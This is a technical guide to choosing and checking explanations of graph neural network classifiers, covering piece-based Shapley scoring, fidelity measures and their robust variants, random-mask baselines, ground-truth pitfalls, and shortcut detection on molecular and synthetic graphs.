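If the graph divides into 15 pieces or fewer, running the classifier on every combination of pieces is usually the best choice. This takes at most 32,768 runs and gives exact Shapley values and interactions for those pieces. For a molecule with five fragments, it takes under a second on most computers, so there is little reason to rely only on running each fragment by itself. The results still depend on how the graph is divided, and a motif split between two pieces will appear as an interaction between them.

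When the boundaries of the pieces are uncertain, a method that works with atoms or bonds is more suitable. GraphSHAP-IQ is the best option for small molecules if the model has one or two layers and a linear readout. For other models, SubgraphX is reasonable if the explanation should be one connected group and a few minutes per graph is acceptable. EiG-Search can screen thousands of molecules, but the user should also delete pairs of high-scoring pieces in a sample of them to find cases where either piece alone suffices. A molecule with ten pieces has only 45 pairs to test.

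Large graphs require sampling orders, and the number sampled should depend on how strongly the parts interact. In the "either suffices" example, each order gives a step of 0 or 6, so an estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.3, and 1,000 orders reduce it to about 0.1. For community B in the 15-node graph, whose steps range only from 0.81 to 1.79, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.03.

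In a graph with thousands of nodes, even EiG-Search becomes slow. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges, and each run also takes longer, so doubling the graph roughly quadruples the time. With sampled orders of communities, the number of runs doesn't depend on how many nodes each community contains. For example, 100 orders of 20 communities take about 2,000 runs. The user can then divide only the highest-scoring communities into smaller pieces and score those the same way.

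## Checking an explanation before relying on it

Most explainers mark some part of the graph regardless of what the model has learned, so a marked part is not by itself evidence of what the model learned. A user needs tests that a bad explanation would fail. Starting with the quickest tests saves work, because an explanation that fails one needs no further testing.

### Random masks of the same size

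A high Fid+ means little unless it is compared with the score of randomly chosen nodes. Suppose a classifier follows the benzene rule exactly and a molecule has one ring, so that deleting any of the ring's six atoms changes the label. For this case, the table gives the expected label-form scores of masks that mark each atom at random.

| Chance of marking each atom | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.00 |
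| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The ring would score 1 and 0. But marking a random fifth of the atoms gives a Fid+ of 0.74, and marking a random four fifths gives nearly 1.

The two scores in the middle row are equal because the mask marks each node with probability one half, which would have the same effect on any dataset, not just benzene. The unmarked nodes are also a random half of the graph. Fid− uses the model's output on the marked half and Fid+ uses its output on the unmarked half, so over many masks the two averages must agree. Calderaro and colleagues used this mask as their random baseline, so its Fid+ of 0.411 on ba_house_cycle is also roughly its Fid−. Because that score measures the effect of removing half the graph, it isn't a suitable baseline for a six-node explanation, which needs to be compared with six random nodes.

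*Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), a comparison on node classification, avoids differences in size by keeping the top 25% of edges or features from every method, including the random ones. Where explanations vary in size, the user can draw 100 random sets of nodes for each graph, each the same size as the explanation, and count how many change the output at least as much as the explanation does. A count of five or fewer is reassuring, but a count of 30 means the explanation is hardly better than chance.

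The random sets should also be similar in shape to the explanation. Removing community A from the 15-node graph cuts only two edges to the rest, whereas removing five scattered nodes would damage all three communities. Scattered sets tend to do more harm when removed and to keep less evidence when run alone. The user can match a connected explanation by starting each set at a random node and repeatedly adding random neighbours. Drawing whole communities at random is a weak test in a small graph, because with three communities a random pick matches the explanation one time in three.

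*GInX-Eval* also uses baselines that test the measure rather than the explainer. One is the ground-truth explanation, and another is its inverse, which scores each edge as 1 minus its true importance. If the model uses the planted pattern, a sound measure should rank the ground truth above random scores, and random scores above the inverse.

### Fidelity on more natural inputs

An explanation can beat random masks and still owe its score to the model's odd behaviour on fragments. Robust fidelity, from *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, reduces this risk by changing only a small part of the graph at a time. Let $E_\alpha$ be a random selection that includes each edge with probability α. For a graph G with explanation m and predicted class y, the measures are

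$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = f(G)_y - \mathbb{E}\big[f(G - E_{\alpha_1}(m))_y\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = f(G)_y - \mathbb{E}\big[f(m + E_{\alpha_2}(G - m))_y\big]$$

averaged over all graphs. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary measures. The paper uses 0.1 and 0.9, with 50 random selections per graph. If a graph has 26 edges and six of them form a house, the ordinary Fid− runs the model on six edges, while the robust version runs it on about 24. All nodes stay in place, so the readout always combines the same number of vectors.

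The researchers created explanations of known quality by removing up to 90% of the correct explanation's edges and adding up to 90% of the edges outside it. They correlated each measure with the edit distance, the number of edges by which the altered explanation differs from the correct one. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+ and +1 for Fid−. The table shows the results for graph classification with a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the neighbours' vectors.

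| Dataset and model | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| MUTAG, GCN | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs, GIN | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| MUTAG, GIN | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The ordinary measures were nearly useless for the GCN on MUTAG but worked well for the GIN on the same molecules, so the size of the problem depends on the model. For one MUTAG molecule, a deliberately wrong explanation had a Fid+ of 0.697 and a Fid− of −0.030. The correct explanation scored worse on both, at 0.619 and 0.627. It scored better on both robust measures, with a Fid+ of 0.092 against 0.056 for the wrong explanation, and a Fid− of 0.303 against 0.352.

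The perfect correlations probably overstate how well robust fidelity works in practice, because random damage to a correct explanation is easy to rank, whereas real explainers make systematic mistakes. The robust measures also failed completely in one node-classification test, Tree-Grid with a GIN, where they ranked worse explanations higher. With α₁ at 0.1, both bonds of a nitro group survive in 81% of the random selections, so the average for a small group depends on the few runs that remove a bond. Robust scores are also expected to be lower, because part of the explanation stays in the graph. For example, GECo's Fid+ on ba_house_cycle fell from 0.929 to 0.443 under a robust measure. It is therefore more useful to compare a robust score with the score of random masks under the same measure.

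*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, adds a second step. It further trains a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10% of their elements randomly deleted, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. It then deletes half of the explanation at random, but never more than 10% of the whole input. In a graph with 60 edges, an explanation of eight edges would lose four, and one of 20 edges would lose six instead of ten.

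The tests of F-Fidelity covered images, time series and text, but not graphs. They again damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. For one explainer on small photographs, the correlation was 0.81 for Fid+, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity, where −1 was ideal. Fid+ therefore tended to give noisier explanations higher scores, and even F-Fidelity was far from perfect. On text, the ordinary measures worked almost as well as the others.

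The difference between images and text matches how much accuracy the models lost when input was missing. Deleting 10% of the pixels cut an image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 42%, while deleting 10% of the words cut a text classifier's accuracy only from 82% to 80%. Zheng and colleagues recommend running this test before choosing a measure. For a graph classifier, the user can randomly delete 5% and then 10% of the edges in the test graphs. If accuracy barely changes, ordinary fidelity is probably good enough for explanations that contain about that share of the edges.

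A drawback of F-Fidelity is that it judges the explanation against the copy rather than the original model. In one time-series experiment, the extra training raised accuracy on complete inputs from 82% to 86%, so the copy made different predictions from the original. ROAR, an older approach, changes the model even more by retraining it on data with the explainer's chosen parts removed. The retrained model can then learn to identify the class from what is missing, for example if the explainer removes rings from one class and chains from the other.

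F-Fidelity can also help choose the size of an explanation. Under idealised assumptions, including a correct ranking of the parts, its Fid+ score rises until the explanation reaches the right size and eventually falls as irrelevant parts dilute it. In the 60-edge graph with a true explanation of six edges, the score would rise until the explanation has six edges and fall beyond 12. A user could plot this curve before setting SubgraphX's size limit.

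### Methods graded by their own runs

GECo chooses communities by running the model on each one alone, and Fid− then runs the model on the chosen communities alone. A low Fid− therefore partly results from how GECo chooses communities. Any misleading behaviour by the model on fragments raises a community's score in isolation and also improves Fid−.

For example, with the model that recognises only houses, GECo may select a community of background nodes as evidence for "cycle". The model still predicts "cycle" when given only that community, so Fid− is zero, the best possible score. But the model also predicts "cycle" when the community is removed, so Fid+ is zero too, which shows that the explanation is wrong.

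A check should give most weight to a kind of run that the method did not use to choose its explanation. For methods that use isolated runs, the better checks are removal runs and robust fidelity. SeeExplainer and the edge ranking in EiG-Search use removal runs, so Fid− is a more independent test of their choices, although EiG-Search later uses both Fid+ and Fid− to choose the explanation's size.

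### Five problems with ground truth

Comparing an explanation with a planted pattern or a known chemical group requires no unusual inputs. However, in a 2021 paper, Faber and colleagues identified five situations in which this comparison is unfair to the explainer or too easy on it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews their argument. The examples below adapt it to graph classification.

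A model that recognises only houses can still predict "cycle" by default, through its bias terms. No explainer can find the cycle in this case, because the model does not use it. If the model confidently predicts "cycle" for several backgrounds that contain neither motif, the planted cycle is the wrong standard for judging explanations of that class.

The model may need only part of the pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that a square or a triangle identified several types of node nearly as well as the complete house motif. It proposes searching for the smallest motif that still predicts the class reliably and using that as the ground truth. A test that needs less computation is to delete the pattern's edges one at a time, leaving the background in place. If the predicted label stays the same without an edge, the explainer should not lose points for omitting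 it.

A simple rule can sometimes find the correct explanation without consulting the model, for instance by marking a node's nearest neighbours or the nodes with the highest PageRank (a score for how central a node is). Agarwal and colleagues note that in some benchmarks even a random node or edge can match the ground truth. In graph classification, the user could compare the explainer with rules that mark the nodes with the most edges or the densest community. If the explainer does no better than these rules, the comparison doesn't show that it responds to the model.

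If a model never learned the task, a correct explanation of its behaviour will not match the ground-truth pattern. The two MUTAG classifiers in the robust fidelity experiments had test accuracies of 0.81 and 0.82, so they mislabelled almost one test molecule in five. Even a perfect explainer would therefore be likely to show some mismatch with the known toxic groups. Agreement with ground truth is most informative for models with nearly perfect accuracy, and only on the graphs they label correctly.

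Some architectures force the model to use nodes outside the pattern. With a mean readout, for instance, every background node affects the average, so an explanation that marks some of them may describe the model accurately. Training a second model with a different readout can show whether the extra nodes disappear from the explanation.

Ground truth is still useful. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked explainers by their accuracy against ground truth and by a combined score for necessity and sufficiency. The two rankings were similar on three datasets, including a mutagenicity dataset. But agreement on small, familiar patterns may not extend to larger ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that the leading explainers failed on graphs with large ground-truth explanations, so results for five-node house patterns are not a reliable guide when the important pieces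 contain dozens of nodes.

### Randomised and retrained models

An explanation of a trained model should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this test for image classifiers and found that some popular methods produced similar pictures for trained and randomised networks.

The user keeps the communities fixed, replaces the model's weights with random ones, and scores each community for the class that the randomised model predicts. With three communities and 20 randomised models, chance would put community A first about seven times. If A comes first 18 times, its high rank probably reflects its size or density, and the trained model's result is weak evidence that training mattered. A sum readout makes an effect of size more likely, since larger pieces tend to get more extreme outputs.

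Retraining the model from a different random start tests whether the explanation is specific to one set of weights. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GNNs to distinguish Erdős–Rényi graphs from Barabási–Albert graphs of 300 nodes. Each node had four features: its degree, its clustering coefficient (the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are linked), the average degree of its neighbours, and its core number. A node's core number is the largest k for which it belongs to a sub-graph where every node has at least k neighbours.

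Every model reached 100% accuracy, but GNNExplainer's feature scores varied with the architecture, the number of layers, the length of the node vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant. The scores were also unstable in a harder task based on four real networks, including the internet and US airports.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also object that degree was often not the top feature, although the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degrees. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a model could separate the classes perfectly by core number alone, and an explainer that reported this would be correct. In the Barabási–Albert graphs, each new node arrives with three edges. The newest node in any sub-graph therefore has at most three neighbours there, so no core number can exceed 3, and almost every node has a core number of exactly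 3. Core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph with as many edges.

The variation between seeds is more worrying, but it could arise either because the retrained model uses different features or because GNNExplainer returns different answers for the same model. Nerini and colleagues measured the second effect by explaining the same prediction repeatedly. GNNExplainer scored between 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 means identical results, so retraining may account for most of the variation. This is only a guess, because they studied nodes and edges rather than whole graphs.

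Isolated runs of a fixed model involve no randomness, which makes the result easier to interpret. If A ranks first in only one of five retrained models, the score can still be correct for that model, but it gives a chemist little reason to think that A matters in general. Disagreement between retrained models is not a failure for someone investigating one model's error.

### Small changes to the graph

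*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) defines stability as giving consistent explanations when the input changes slightly. A common test adds a few nodes or edges and compares the explanations before and after. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that predictions are also sensitive to the input. If the model starts responding to something else, the explanation ought to change.

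The user can reduce this problem by keeping only the altered graphs for which the model's output stays close to the original output, for example within 0.1 in log-odds. A similar output doesn't guarantee that the model reached it in the same way, but it makes large changes in the explanation harder to justify. For molecules, the alteration should also be chemically possible, since a random extra bond tests the model on a structure that won't occur in real data.

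Altering the graph can change a community-based explanation by changing the scores, the partition, or both. Scoring the old communities in the altered graph isolates the effect on the scores, and detecting the communities again shows the combined effect. If A keeps a score near +3.6 under the old partition but disappears from the explanation under the new one, the instability comes from the community detection rather than the model.

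Stability alone proves little, because an explainer that always marks the node with the most edges would be highly stable. Conversely, *Zorro* (2021) notes that an explanation can preserve the prediction well but score poorly for stability.

### The partition, the reference and the limit

The user also makes three choices that the model does not determine: how to partition the graph, which reference output counts as no evidence, and where to limit extreme scores. Varying them takes little computation. Three partitions, two references and two limits give 12 combinations, but only the partitions require new runs of the model on the pieces. Each new reference takes at most a few runs, and a new limit takes none.

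To check the partition, the user can compare explanations at several resolutions, as with GECo. If no node appears in all of them, the explanation mostly reflects the choice of resolution.

An isolated score changes sign where the reference output equals the piece's own output, so the reference can be checked without trying many values. In the 15-node graph, A supports the positive class for references below 0.90, B for those below 0.50, and C for those below 0.10. Only B is therefore in doubt across the plausible references between 0.20 and 0.50. A's score also stays above the threshold of +2 for references up to about 0.55.

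The limit on extreme scores rarely matters within one graph, but it can determine the result of a comparison across graphs. Suppose one chemical group scores +3 in each of four molecules. Another scores 0 in three molecules, and its score in the fourth exceeds any limit that might be chosen.

| Limit | Average, first group | Average, second group |
|---|---|---|
| ±13.8 | 3.00 | 3.45 |
| ±7 | 3.00 | 1.75 |

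The ranking reverses even though the model's outputs haven't changed. Using medians would avoid this, because they are 3 and 0 under either limit. Reporting the share of molecules in which each group scores above +2 would also avoid it, and those shares are 100% and 25%.

### Benchmarks and conflicting rankings

Published comparisons can help choose a method, but the winner depends on what they measure. Nerini and colleagues released the largest recent comparison in July 2026, covering eight explainers and ten tasks, with about two million explanations of two-layer models. The tasks involve labelling nodes and edges, not whole graphs. The comparison excluded SubgraphX and PGExplainer, among other methods, through requirements such as an open-source licence and scores for both features and edges.

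To measure faithfulness, they delete edges or replace features in the explainer's order and in many random orders. Their score, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the output further than a random order does. The table gives the averages for node classification, along with the number of edge deletions needed to change the prediction.

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Edge deletions needed |
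|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 37.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 38.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 42.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 43.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 42.1 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 61.4 |

GNNExplainer ranks third for features but seventh for edges, while deconvolution ranks higher for edges than for features. GNNExplainer also has much lower edge pertinence than layer-wise relevance propagation, yet it needs slightly fewer deletions. The deletion counts have standard deviations of 22 or more, so they barely distinguish the methods, except for GraphMask.

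An explainer can have a pertinence below 0.5 without being worse than random, because ties count as failures and lower the score when many deletions have no effect. Nerini and colleagues explain this in their results, but their practical guidelines still advise rejecting any explanation below 0.5. Redundant evidence could produce such ties, so a user should look at the deletion curves before following that advice.

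Two other benchmarks are more relevant to scoring pieces of molecules. GNNX-Bench examines how stable perturbation-based explainers are and how much they depend on the model's architecture, and B-XAIC provides molecular datasets for testing explainers.

Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default for most tasks because it scored near the top and took less than 0.03 seconds per explanation. It could also serve as another baseline for piece-scoring. The user can add up the Input×Gradient scores of the nodes in each community and check whether the top community is the one that the isolated runs selected. If it is, two quite different calculations give the same result. If not, a removal run on each of the two communities is a quick way to find out which one the prediction depends on.

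## What the scores can and cannot show about the model

Suppose community A in the 15-node graph has passed every check and is both sufficient and necessary for the positive label. This result describes how the model's output depends on its input, and anyone with the model can confirm it. It does not show how the network computes its answer, whether A causes the real-world property that the label describes, or whether the model treats other graphs the same way.

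### Behaviour and mechanism

Highlighted nodes can show what a GNN uses, but *DT+GNN* points out that they do not show how it uses them. Two networks can behave identically but compute their answers differently. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand so that each detects one known chemical motif. They gave each network two alternative readouts, one that takes a maximum over the nodes and one that uses a smoother form of "at least one node matches". Both versions classified millions of molecules without an error.

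Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one, ranked the motif's atoms above all others in every positive molecule for 11 of the 14 networks with the smoother readout. With the maximum readout, it did so for only one network. A removal run would give the same result for both versions, because deleting the only copy of the motif changes the label in both. Label changes therefore don't depend on how the network is built, so they cannot reveal its design.

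A high score for a ring doesn't show that the network detects rings. If all atoms have the same features, every node in a six-node ring has two neighbours identical to itself, and so does every node in a graph of two separate triangles. A graph convolution therefore gives all these nodes the same vector, and the network gives both graphs the same output. Matuszek and colleagues left ring-shaped motifs out of their benchmark because standard message passing cannot, in general, detect specific cycles. A classifier that is accurate on benzene probably relies on atom features or on short stretches of the ring.

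Claims about how a network reaches its predictions require access to its internals. In *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025) approximate the decision function with a layer of logical rules that describe how the node vectors lead to the prediction.

Deleting a nitro group from the input tests the model, so the result supports a causal claim about the model's output. A laboratory test would be needed to show whether the real molecule would stop being mutagenic without that group.

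### Classes defined by absence

A missing benzene ring has no atoms to mark, so Matuszek and colleagues expect an explainer to give roughly equal scores to all atoms in a molecule without the ring. They count an explanation as successful if no atom's score lies more than 1.5 interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of the scores) outside that middle half. This test works for atoms but not for a handful of communities. With only three scores and the usual way of computing quartiles, no score can lie that far out, so every explanation of the 15-node graph would pass.

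High scores are also easy to get for such a class. *GIN-Graph* (2025) shows two graphs that a classifier assigned to the non-mutagenic class with nearly 100% probability, although neither had any meaningful structure. Their graph vectors were also close to the average for real graphs, with cosine similarities above 0.9.

When a classifier predicts that a class is absent, finding out what would have to be added is more informative than scoring the pieces already there. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) describes a generator that edits a molecule until the classifier changes its label. In one molecule without a benzene ring, the generator replaced the nitrogen in a pyridine ring with carbon, which completed a benzene ring and changed the label. This edit clearly explains the negative prediction by showing that the model would predict "benzene" if the nitrogen were carbon, which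 no score for an existing piece can express.

The generator changed the label of 94.8% of the sampled molecules. Among the edited graphs that were valid molecules, 86.4% had actually gained or lost a benzene ring. Every edit meant to remove a ring succeeded, so all the failures came from edits meant to create one. In those cases the classifier predicted "benzene" for a molecule that had no benzene ring, so the edits exposed errors in the classifier as well as explaining its correct predictions.

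### Size, density and counts

On PROTEINS, a dataset where the task is to recognise enzymes, *DT+GNN* learned to count the nodes that represent certain chemical structures. It predicts "enzyme" if there are not too many, regardless of how the nodes are connected. An even simpler rule works for the AIDS dataset, which labels compounds by their activity against HIV. In their paper on formal explanations, Azzolin and colleagues found that a rule based mainly on whether the number of nodes passes a cut-off of about 13 was almost perfect.

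Sub-graph scores are misleading when a model classifies graphs by their total size. For example, a model might assign compounds with 13 or fewer atoms to class S and larger ones to class L.

| Compound | Prediction | One piece alone | One piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 atoms in three pieces of four | S | S | S |
| 20 atoms in four pieces of five | L | S | L |

In the first compound, every piece is sufficient for the prediction but none is necessary, the same result a molecule with three benzene rings would give. In the second, every piece counts against the prediction when the model runs on it alone, and removing it has no effect. Both sets of results are correct, but neither includes size.

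The user can check whether the scores depend on sub-graph size by plotting them against the number of nodes in each sub-graph. The user can also fit a simple model to the classifier's predictions, using only each graph's number of nodes and its count of each atom type. If the simple model agrees with the classifier on nearly every test graph, the user has little reason to explain the predictions by particular sub-graphs.

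Differences in size can also be mistaken for evidence of structure. In *Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations*, Brekin, Moldavskaya and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer (the type of network used in language models) to reverse sequences. They turned its internal state for each sequence into a graph and trained GNNs to predict whether the Transformer's answer was wrong. The best GNN, which also received the Transformer's confidence, reached an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.799 for confidence alone. Confidence combined with sequence length reached 0.840, so length could account for the GNN's advantage. Among sequences of equal length, the GNN did slightly worse than confidence alone (0.806 compared with 0.817).

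A similar problem occurred with brain scans, where recording length alone separated two emotional conditions with an AUC of 0.941. Cutting all recordings to the same length reduced the AUC to 0.5, or chance. The equivalent precaution when scoring sub-graphs and communities is to compare graphs of equal size. If a community scores high only in large graphs, its score may depend on graph size.

Their other experiment shows the risk of crediting structure when the evidence is local. It used published graphs of 379 brain regions, in which each edge was already a small prediction of the person's mental state. Averaging the edges at each region and applying logistic regression gave an AUC of 0.999, and a three-layer GNN gave 0.996. A community in such a graph could score high because many of its edges are individually informative, even if their arrangement is irrelevant. The user can test for this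 by rewiring the links inside the community, keeping the node features, and running the model again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation shouldn't mention a pattern of links.

### Evidence spread over the whole graph

Some predictions can't be explained by a small part of the graph. Suppose a graph has ten communities, each of which adds 0.3 to the log-odds, and the reference output is 0.50. The whole graph has log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95. Any one community alone gives 0.57, and removing one lowers the output only to 0.94. No community scores near the fixed threshold of +2, so that threshold correctly selects none. In a real graph the scores would differ a little, and GECo's mean rule would select the communities that happened to score slightly above average.

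Azzolin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this in their study of faithfulness measures. They consider injective GNNs, which never give different inputs the same internal vectors. Whatever weights such a model has learned, the only strictly sufficient and strictly necessary explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph, because every node affects the output at least slightly. A useful explanation therefore has to leave out small effects, and the user should state how small.

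They also found real cases in SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment, and in LBAPcore, a molecular dataset. The models' own explanations tended to cover the entire graph with nearly identical scores. Agarwal and colleagues saw explainers fail on graphs with large ground-truth explanations, where eight explainers had an average unfaithfulness of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1.

If no community stands out, the user can add communities in order of their scores and report how many it takes to reach the original prediction. If it takes eight out of ten, reporting that number describes the model more accurately than a picture with two communities highlighted.

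### Shortcuts that coincide with the motif

High evidence for the correct class does not prove that the model is right for the right reason. The Tree-Cycle dataset is a balanced binary tree with cycles attached, and the task is to find the nodes in the cycles. Apart from the root, only cycle nodes have exactly two neighbours. *DT+GNN* learned to detect nodes adjacent to a node with exactly two neighbours, and it classified them after two layers, before any node could have received information from a whole cycle.

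The same shortcut could work for whole graphs if the task were to tell trees with a cycle from trees without one. The cycle would be sufficient and necessary, and it would match the ground truth exactly, even if the model classified the graphs without testing whether the chain of nodes closes. Only graphs in which the cycle and the shortcut occur separately can show which one the model relies on.

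| Graph | Correct label | Label from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with a cycle | cycle | cycle |
| Tree alone | no cycle | no cycle |
| Tree with an open chain of nodes | no cycle | cycle |
| Tree with a cycle that has an extra node on each corner | cycle | no cycle |

An ordinary test set contains only the first two kinds, so the model could reach 100% accuracy on it. In the third kind, each node along the chain has two neighbours, and in the fourth, the extra nodes give every corner at least three neighbours. Running the model on a few dozen graphs of each of these kinds would answer the question.

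*GNNInterpreter* (2022) applied this kind of test to a classifier with over 99% accuracy. A generator had produced typical graphs for each class, and some differed from the true motif, which suggested that the model relied on features that were only partly correct. A test with eight near-miss motifs built to contain those features confirmed this, as the classifier wrongly assigned a large share of the graphs containing them to the real class. *L2XGNN* (2022) describes another model whose correct predictions mostly coincided with a cycle, which was the wrong motif.

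Scores are harder to interpret for real molecules, because users often don't know which shortcuts are available. *DT+GNN* reports that every molecule in MUTAG contains an NO₂ group, so the group's presence can't distinguish the classes, yet several papers count it as the correct explanation. A simple rule based on node degrees reaches 89% accuracy. Some papers also call the larger Mutagenicity dataset MUTAG, so it is worth checking which dataset a result refers to. If the NO₂ group scores high, it helps to compare its scores in molecules from both classes. Similar scores would mean that something else decides the label.

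Edits to a single molecule can also help show what the model responds to. In one edit from *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, the generator replaced a carbon in the benzene ring with nitrogen, and the label changed. The generator left the molecule's thiophene ring unchanged, though it is also aromatic. In that molecule, at least, the model was responding to something more specific than aromatic rings in general.

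### Explanations that look faithful but are not

An explanation can pass the usual tests of faithfulness and still leave out everything the model uses. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show this for self-explainable models, where one network selects a sub-graph and a second network predicts the label from it. In their example, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The first network can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node for "more blue" and the green node otherwise. The second network can then predict the label from that node's colour. The model is always right, but its explanation is a single green or violet node and includes none of the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

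Researchers deliberately trained models to produce such explanations to find out which tests detect them. On MUTAG, Fid+ rejected only about 5% of them, and Fid− rejected between 21% and 70%, depending on the model. Similar explanations also appeared in ordinary training when the settings favoured very small sub-graphs. One model reached 99% accuracy on the coloured graphs while often highlighting the green and violet nodes. Other models explained their predictions well, including one that correctly marked the digits in images of handwritten numbers.

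This trick cannot occur in piece-scoring, because the classifier is fixed before the explainer chooses anything, and no trained selector can pass it coded information. The weakness of the tests still matters, since Fid− uses only one altered graph. Azzolin and colleagues propose the extension sufficiency test (EST), which keeps the explanation fixed, adds back many different parts of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the output. With 50 altered graphs per explanation, EST rejected 94% to 97% of the planted explanations on MUTAG but only about half on the coloured graphs.

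The test needs no sampling for whole communities. In the 15-node graph, all four combinations that contain A get a positive label, so A passes, although C can lower the output by 0.30. B fails because the output for B and C together is only 0.20.

The test can reject a good explanation because one of the altered graphs was unlike the training data, and it cannot detect padding, since adding irrelevant nodes to a sufficient explanation leaves it sufficient. Common measures of necessity also miss padding. Suppose only one edge matters and the explanation contains either two edges or ten. A measure that deletes each edge with a probability of 30% removes the important one 30% of the time in both cases. Deleting exactly one edge at random removes it half the time from the small explanation and a tenth of the time from the large one. In their earlier study of faithfulness measures, Azzolin and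 colleagues therefore recommend deleting a fixed number of edges. When they enlarged one model's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, their measure fell from 54 to 34, while robust Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

### From one graph to a class

A part of a graph that decides one prediction may be irrelevant to another. In *CastX*, Yu, Chen and colleagues describe a carbon–carbon bond that had an effect of 0.35 in one mutagenic molecule. Its average effect over a group of similar molecules was only 0.03, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.5). They conclude that the bond is spurious and remove it from the explanation.

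That conclusion is too strong if the aim is to explain the one molecule. The model may have responded to the bond in that molecule, and an average over other graphs can't rule this out. The group also consisted of variants that the method made by randomly adding and removing edges in the original. The average therefore describes graphs similar to one molecule and is weak evidence about mutagenic molecules as a class.

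ProtGNN and PGIB are self-explainable models that aim to explain classes directly by learning typical sub-graphs, or prototypes, for each class. However, in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the prototypes with the highest weights and found that the predictions changed very little. Earlier evaluations had only checked how the prototypes explained single graphs. Liu and colleagues designed the masking test alongside a competing method, so an independent repetition would be useful.

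Collecting more explanations does not always help. Azzolin and colleagues note in their paper on formal explanations that the smallest explanations cannot distinguish the rule "has an edge" from the rule "has no isolated node", even when pooled over the whole class. A single counterexample can distinguish them, such as a graph with one edge and an isolated node, which the first rule labels positive and the second labels negative.

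A claim about frequency is more modest and easier to support. The user can randomly sample 50 nitro-containing molecules that the model labels mutagenic and remove the nitro group from each. If the label changes in all 50, the true share of exceptions is probably below about 6% (at 95% confidence). This result applies only to molecules like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover molecules without a nitro group that the model labels mutagenic, for which it must be using something else.

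### The case for piece scores

Despite these limits, the methods have the advantage of needing only the model's outputs, so they work on any architecture and on commercial models whose weights are secret. Matuszek and colleagues note that when a gradient method marks an unexpected atom, the cause may be the explainer or the model. The claim that removing an atom changes the label avoids this ambiguity, because another person can delete the atom and check the label.

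However, repeating the runs does not guarantee a good choice of pieces. In one molecule where the network's exact rule was known, SubgraphX gave importance to several atoms outside the motif. Because its score combines many runs, readers should also see the results of the simple runs on the final piece.

### Two statements of a finding

The results for the 15-node graph justify the following statement:

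We cut the communities out of this graph and ran the trained model on them. Community A alone gives a positive probability of 0.90, compared with 0.20 for the graph with neutral features. The label stays positive whichever other communities we keep with A, but removing A changes it to negative. We have not tested other graphs.

The next statement goes too far, although it refers to the same runs:

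> The model has learned to recognise the structure of community A, which is what makes graphs positive.

The user can say that the model recognises a structure only if the score falls when they rewire A's links and keep its node features the same. They would need to test a random sample of other graphs to extend the claim to those graphs. Running the model cannot establish what makes a graph positive in reality.
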